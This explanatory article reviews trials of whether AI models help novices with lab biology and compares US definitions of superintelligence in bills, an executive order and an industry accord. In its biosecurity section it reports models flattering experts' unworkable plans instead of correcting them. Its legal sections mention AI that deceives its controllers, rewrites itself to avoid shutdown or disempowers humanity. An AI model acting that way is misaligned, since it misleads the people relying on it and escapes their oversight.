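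The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four people with models managed this (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit that ran the trial, also gives the results for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
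| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of the differences in the four main tasks was statistically significant when Hong and colleagues counted every participant. But people with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to models multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so access might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half. They put the probability of some benefit at about 85%.

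With such low success rates, the trial was too small to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the actual rates, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not have a huge effect on beginners' success, but weak evidence against a moderate effect.

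Over the eight weeks, participants with access to the models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups said YouTube was their most useful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold a tool. Those who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

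### Missing skill or bad advice?

Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the small effect. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing and surgery, which people learn by watching someone skilled and by failing many times. An article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs says that instructions written in one laboratory need changes before they work in another, because water, equipment and local expertise differ. So even detailed step-by-step advice may not be enough.

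*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that relying on this barrier creates a false sense of security. One of its examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out the complicated chemistry needed to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes acquire difficult practical skills. It is weaker evidence of how often people succeed, or of what they could do in biology, where the materials are alive and may die for reasons a beginner can't see.

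*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of the trial, found that many people failed the DNA task because they chose the wrong materials or method. The task begins with this choice, which people can make entirely on a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. But many had also requested extra materials, and their notebooks showed that they later used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a method that could work.

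The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). The people who chose correctly may have been better in the laboratory, so the others might have done worse than 41% even with good advice. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice on a step that requires comparing sequences and working out what fits together. This was a failure of reasoning, not of access to information or manual skill.

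It also makes the trial less reassuring about future models. A model that reasons better can correct a bad plan before someone starts, though it can't give them manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found.

### Why the trial doesn't settle the question for later models

GPT-5 became available to participants only for about the last 12 of the 39 sessions, so most of their experience was with older models. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological abilities came out in the six months before Active Site published its results. Active Site plans to publish a second trial later in 2026.

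How much a model helps depends as much on the user as on the model. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former bioweapons scientists, told Hindustan Times that people who need a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices because they can ask more precise questions and catch more errors. It predicts that specialists will gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. The review also cites AI systems that have planned and carried out physical experiments by themselves, so automation could make some manual skill less important.

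Other features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack. Participants received a working laboratory and all the materials, did simplified versions of some tasks, and didn't have to combine the steps into one project. A higher success rate in a repeat of the trial would show that models help beginners more with laboratory work, but not that those beginners could build a weapon.

GPT-6 Astra seems to know more than it can use well when planning experiments. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, each up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. Astra met 40.8% of the marking criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The tasks concern drug discovery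 and genomics, not weapons, and the criteria follow what each laboratory decided, so an equally sensible alternative might lose marks. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with Astra, so its effect on beginners is unknown.

### Help with known weapons and with novel ones

In 2024 OpenAI distinguished two ways AI could increase the risk, by giving more people access to known threats and by helping to create new ones. OpenAI later turned this distinction into two thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches "High" if it can meaningfully help people with basic training create known threats, and "Critical" if it can enable experts to develop highly dangerous novel ones. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds also separate known weapons from novel ones.

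This boundary roughly follows the one between retrieval and reasoning. Help with a known weapon is mostly finding, explaining and correcting what others have already done, though the trial shows that even this takes reasoning. A novel weapon has no published design to retrieve. High scores on troubleshooting tests are therefore more relevant to the lower threshold than to the higher one.

According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" meaningful help for novices. This is a much weaker claim than saying the models did help. Companies can treat a model as dangerous even when a laboratory trial finds no significant uplift, because the trial couldn't rule out meaningful help either. Such caution seems reasonable when a mistake could be catastrophic, but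 it means the label "High" is not itself evidence that a model has helped anyone.

OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex again treats the model as "High" in biology. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that it hasn't crossed CB-2. These judgements are compatible if the model mainly helps skilled people do things they already partly understand. But both companies are assessing their own products, and outsiders can't check all the evidence.

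Hindustan Times describes tests of earlier Anthropic models in which experts with doctorates worked much faster with Mythos and Opus than with the internet alone. They also wrote better plans for complex virology experiments, but every plan contained an error serious enough to make the experiment fail. The models tended to encourage experts who proposed unworkable ideas instead of telling them to try something else.

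No published experiment has tested whether AI can help someone make a real pathogen, and making parts of a biological weapon to find out would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers will therefore have to keep estimating the risk from harmless substitutes, probably with help from governments. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will try, among other things, to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon, but up to two-thirds of its funding would come from companies whose models it may need to judge.

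## Superintelligence in United States law and policy, 2025 to 2026

Legislators, campaigners and the president have all defined superintelligence since September 2025. Their definitions range from a machine that outperforms everybody at nearly everything to a program that suggests items to add to an online shopping basket. A company decides what it means to rate its own model "High" in biology, but courts can enforce a definition in a statute. Under one bill before Congress, people who build a superintelligence could go to prison for up to 20 years.

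### Two definitions from 2025

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme. According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill is meant to give Congress test results so that it can base regulation on evidence. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

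The bill defines "artificial superintelligence" by three features. A system counts if it has all of them, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

- It works autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, pursuing broad objectives.
- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It may be able to change its own functions in ways that could escape human control.

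The second feature requires only human-level ability, which most researchers would call AGI. The other two make the definition much narrower. An oracle that answered every question better than any expert, but only when asked, wouldn't count because it isn't autonomous.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute published the following month, has almost the opposite emphasis. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. They describe superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is close to Bostrom's wording, but it specifies all humans. The encyclopedia article *Superintelligence ban* traces such proposals to debates early this century,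 in which Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that self-improving AI could outpace human oversight.

The oracle would be a superintelligence under the Statement but not under the bill. The reverse is true of an autonomous agent that has the abilities of a competent professional and can rewrite its own code to avoid being switched off. Neither definition includes a system that only stores and finds information.

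### The order that renamed artificial intelligence

On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would stop using the word "artificial" because it makes intelligence sound fake. A week later he signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications.

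The order, which Hindustan Times printed in full, requires agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents "to the maximum extent permitted by law". Agencies don't have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants, and the order can't change the wording of statutes.

The order uses the definition of artificial intelligence that Congress wrote in 2020, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code. It covers machine-based systems that, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Under the definition, these systems take in information about an environment, turn it into models by automated analysis, and use the models to suggest options or actions.

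An online shop's recommendation program can satisfy all of this. Suppose it counts which products customers buy together, and suggests a camping stove to someone who has just put a tent in the basket. The shop's owner set the objective, to sell more. The program takes in purchase records, automatically summarises them as a table of which products go together, and uses the table to make a recommendation that changes what the customer sees. It is therefore a Super Intelligence under the order, even if its suggestions are worse than a shop assistant's, because the statute sets no minimum level of ability. A spam filter that learns from messages people have marked as junk also qualifies. A thermostat with one fixed rule probably doesn't, since it builds no model from data.

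The order's explanation covers a much narrower group of systems. Its first section describes "today's frontier systems" as unlocking new forms of creativity and making previously impossible things possible in science and medicine. That may be a fair description of GPT-6 Astra, but it doesn't justify renaming simpler systems such as spam filters. The drafters seem to have noticed this gap, because they also asked the president's science adviser to propose a new legal definition that reflects the abilities in the first section.

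### Why the administration wanted a new name

The administration has given three reasons. According to the order, the technology has far outgrown what people imagined when the field got its name seventy years ago. Trump argues that "super" is the more accurate word. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman quoted in RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), said the government should use a name that reflects the technology's "full promise and opportunities".

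Hindustan Times says another motive is to improve the technology's poor public image. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

Trump has a point about "artificial", which can mean "fake", as in artificial flowers, though the founders of the field meant "made by people". But "super" is accurate only for systems that exceed some standard, and the order's definition doesn't set one.

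The new name caused confusion even before the order existed. In his United Nations speech, Trump said, "We will only encourage superintelligence." *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, from the progressive news site Common Dreams, reports that Representative Greg Casar replied the next day that Trump wanted to encourage superintelligence even though it could kill countless people. If Trump meant AI in general, he was promising to support an industry, but Casar answered as if he had promised to build a machine that nobody could control. Common Dreams concludes that Trump was evidently unaware of the technical meaning. He may have been, but he also told the delegates that whoever wins superintelligence wins, which makes sense with either meaning.

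### The White House Accord

Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the order. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls watch what models can do, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from getting into technical systems in unintended ways.
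2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Despite its title, the Accord deals with frontier (most advanced) models. It asks every company that trains and deploys such models to adopt the four layers, whether or not the company has signed. The camping-stove program counts as a Super Intelligence under the order, but the Accord asks nothing of its owner. The order doesn't mention the Accord.

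Trump has since used the term in at least one other way, apparently to mean data centres. In a post that RadarOnline reported on 6 November, he said he was completely in favour of Super Intelligence and promised to work with states that want to become rich "by having them". Data centres were under growing scrutiny at the time for their use of electricity and water.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

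Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar use the word in a sense much closer to the research one. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the same day OpenAI released Astra and Greg Brockman suggested it might qualify as AGI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, Sanders introduced the Senate bill (S. 5493) on 23 September and Casar introduced the House bill (H.R. 10538) a day later. Both bills went to committee.

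The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the development of other advanced AI until new safety rules exist, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write and enforce them. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system off the internet or have it disabled.

The sponsors' definition changed between the announcement and the introduction of the bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from 3 September, included any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it also covered systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level. But it left out that bill's requirements for autonomy and self-modification, so its definition was much wider.

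A press release issued the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes systems that "surpass human intelligence". A system exactly as capable as people would therefore have been banned under the summary's wording, but under the press release's wording only if it was dangerous in some other way.

By 23 September the sponsors had settled on the stricter wording. Their release that day, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that can destroy or disempower humanity.

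Suppose, for example, that there are 100 domains. A system that equals people in 40 of them and exceeds them in none could be a superintelligence under the September summary, if 40 is a broad range, but not under the later wording. A system that is slightly better than people in 60 domains and worse in the rest would meet the later wording, because 60 is most of 100 and the sponsors require no particular margin. It still wouldn't meet Bostrom's definition or the Statement's, which both require a large margin in nearly every domain.

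As first summarized, the bill would have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, responded to the announcement by saying that banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake", since better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. That would be a poor description of a ban on superintelligence alone, but it was fairer to a proposal that would have banned human-level systems and paused work on other advanced ones. Casar has since stressed that the bill wouldn't pause all AI, and that he too hopes for medical breakthroughs.

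Like Bostrom's sentence, the later wording doesn't specify which humans a system must exceed. If it means typical adults, a model could be illegal just for surpassing most people's knowledge of law, chemistry and history. Judges would have to decide which humans to use for comparison, and under the US Constitution they can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The Standard reports that only people who *recklessly* break certain provisions could go to prison. This generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so it protects a developer who is honestly surprised by a model's abilities. But a company president who had just told reporters that his model might be AGI would find it hard to claim surprise. The bill would therefore give OpenAI a strong reason never to declare AGI, whereas its old contract with Microsoft rewarded it for declaring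 AGI early.

### Disempowerment, precursors and computing power

The second half of the sponsors' definition concerns danger. The September summary included systems able "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government. The later release added the destruction of humanity and dropped "undermining", which could have covered much milder acts.

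Because "or" joins the two halves of the definition, a system can be a superintelligence without being good at most things. A program that could break into every power grid and keep people out might qualify even if it wrote poorly. This departs from Bostrom's definition, but it fits the bill's purpose and partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's point that danger comes from power rather than intelligence. A library can't satisfy the clause because it doesn't plan or execute anything.

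The difficulty is detecting this ability before a system uses it. Nobody can test it directly, so testers would have to rely on substitutes, as in research on biological weapons. The result may also depend on how much access the system has, and the sponsors' short definition doesn't specify what access testers should assume.

The bill also restricts systems that show early signs of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives three examples of these "superintelligence precursor characteristics": the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar told reporters that the bill is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human input. This is the process Good called an intelligence explosion, and the sponsors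 want to stop it before it produces superintelligence.

Each of these precursors could be common or rare depending on how the law defines it. Models have shown much more uplift in written tests than in the laboratory trial, so a regulator who used written tests would find uplift in many more models. Deception is even broader if it includes bluffing, which poker programs have done well for years. A workable rule would need to exclude such cases, perhaps by counting only systems that mislead the people who are supposed to control them.

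The bill's temporary pause would cover advanced AI systems. The Standard explains that these are generally systems trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, a threshold the head of the new department would adjust every year. Until the department had its staff and rules in place, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already public.

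Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of text. The model that Morris and colleagues mention, with eight billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 7 × 10^23 operations, or about one-fourteenth of the pause's threshold of 10^25. A model trained on the same text would reach the threshold at about 110 billion parameters. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4 took about twice the threshold amount, so the threshold is well below the amount used to train today's leading models. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's threshold for advanced systems is ten times as high, at 10^26.

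A developer can calculate this number before training begins, whereas nobody can measure in advance whether a model will exceed people across most domains. But computing power is only a rough guide to ability. Better methods produce more capable models from the same number of operations, which is presumably why the bill lets the department revise the figure. Two models trained with the same computing power also fall on the same side of the threshold, even if one mostly memorises and the other reasons well.

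### Support and opposition

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), several current employees of AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people shouldn't be playing such games. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe.

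Other people who share the worry don't support the ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call the sponsors deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but he would prefer a more measured approach. Casar said some critics, including people in the industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. The bill would make such agreements a goal of US foreign policy, but the domestic pause would take effect even without them.

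The bill has little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress, and the administration opposes its approach. The Standard notes that Trump's earlier order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release, which is close to what the new department would require.

### The four systems under each text

The table shows which systems each text would cover. The entries for the bill leave out its disempowerment clause. Astra's entry would change if testers found that Astra could meet that clause.

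| Text | Web search engine | Chess engine | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | No | No | No | Doubtful |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Executive Order 14434 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ban bill, summary of 3 September | No | No | Arguably | Probably |
| Ban bill, release of 23 September | No | No | Probably not | Unclear |
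| Ban bill, threshold for the pause | No | No | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

The web search engine is a Super Intelligence under the order because it predicts which pages a person will find most useful and recommends those first. The order is the only one of these texts under which retrieval is enough to qualify. The chess engine also qualifies, at least if it learned to judge positions from data, as the strongest ones now do. It makes decisions that affect a virtual environment, and its programmers set the objective.

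"Match or exceed" might set a low standard. GPT-5 can equal a typical adult at a broad range of written tasks, so a prosecutor could have argued that it was a superintelligence under the first summary, although few researchers would call it one. The case against Astra would have been stronger, because Astra matches or exceeds most people in mathematics, programming and learning new games. Its ARC-AGI-3 score is also higher with a different harness, which shows how much an easy modification can improve a system.

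Under the later wording, whether Astra is a superintelligence depends on what counts as a domain and which people it has to exceed. If it is only an advanced system, OpenAI could presumably keep offering it during the pause but couldn't retrain or fine-tune it. If it is a superintelligence, the bill would have the new department supervise its destruction.

### What the renaming changes

Arnold & Porter advises companies that the order changes very little for now. It alters no statute, places no duties on private parties and contains no penalties. But agencies have begun to change their language, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology has posted a notice that it is updating its communications. The order also commits the executive branch not to "acknowledge" the old terms, so the firm suggests that companies think about their wording when they apply for federal contracts or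 answer an agency's questions, while keeping the original term when they cite an existing law.

The lawyers think the Accord could affect companies more than the document that defines "Super Intelligence," even though the Accord is voluntary and barely uses the term outside its title. A regulator might treat a signatory's broken promise as a deceptive practice, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, could act if a public company's false statement mattered to investors. Customers could write the four layers into their contracts, and courts could come to expect them of a reasonable company.

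A new definition from Congress could matter most. The order gave the science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to send the president draft legislation. Nobody seems to have published a draft by then, but the adviser may still have met the deadline, because the order doesn't require the proposal to be public.

If Congress used the draft to replace the old definition with one that covers only frontier systems, any law that relies on the old one might no longer apply to simpler software, such as a program that screens job applicants. If it kept the old definition and changed only the name, a spam filter would permanently count as a Super Intelligence under federal law. Congress could avoid both problems by defining the two terms separately.

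Trump's public comments go further than the order. On 8 October he posted that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he didn't mention any penalty. On 27 October he promised to ban the old term in "all relevant documents, and everything else". On 28 November, the day of the deadline, he criticised the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream for using it and announced that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, "will soon be making that term mandatory".

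He didn't explain for whom. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes several ways the SEC could put pressure on publicly traded companies. Its staff could issue guidance or ask companies why their filings use the old term. The SEC could also use its power to define terms and declare a similar term misleading. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, with an analysis of the cost to companies, and could be challenged on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. The SEC had published no proposal or statement by the end of that weekend, according to *ஏஐ-க்கு விடைகொடுத்து எஸ்ஐ-க்கு வரவேற்பா?* in Maalaimalar, a Tamil-language newspaper in India. The article adds that the September order doesn't bind independent regulators such as the SEC.

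Free-speech campaigners object to the threat itself. FIRE's *Can Trump force Americans to call AI ‘super intelligence’?* argues that forcing companies to adopt the term, and with it the president's opinion of the technology, would be compelled speech. It accepts that the government can choose the words its employees use at work, and that the president may criticise journalists and promote any term he likes.

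Requiring the term could also undermine the SEC's work to protect investors from misleading claims. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI. If a retailer had to report that it runs on super intelligence because its website recommends products, the filing would comply with the rule but mislead investors who know how researchers use the term.

Company leaders don't have to follow the order, and it is unclear how many will. The Straits Times reports that Elon Musk, the head of SpaceXAI, corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a recent White House event.
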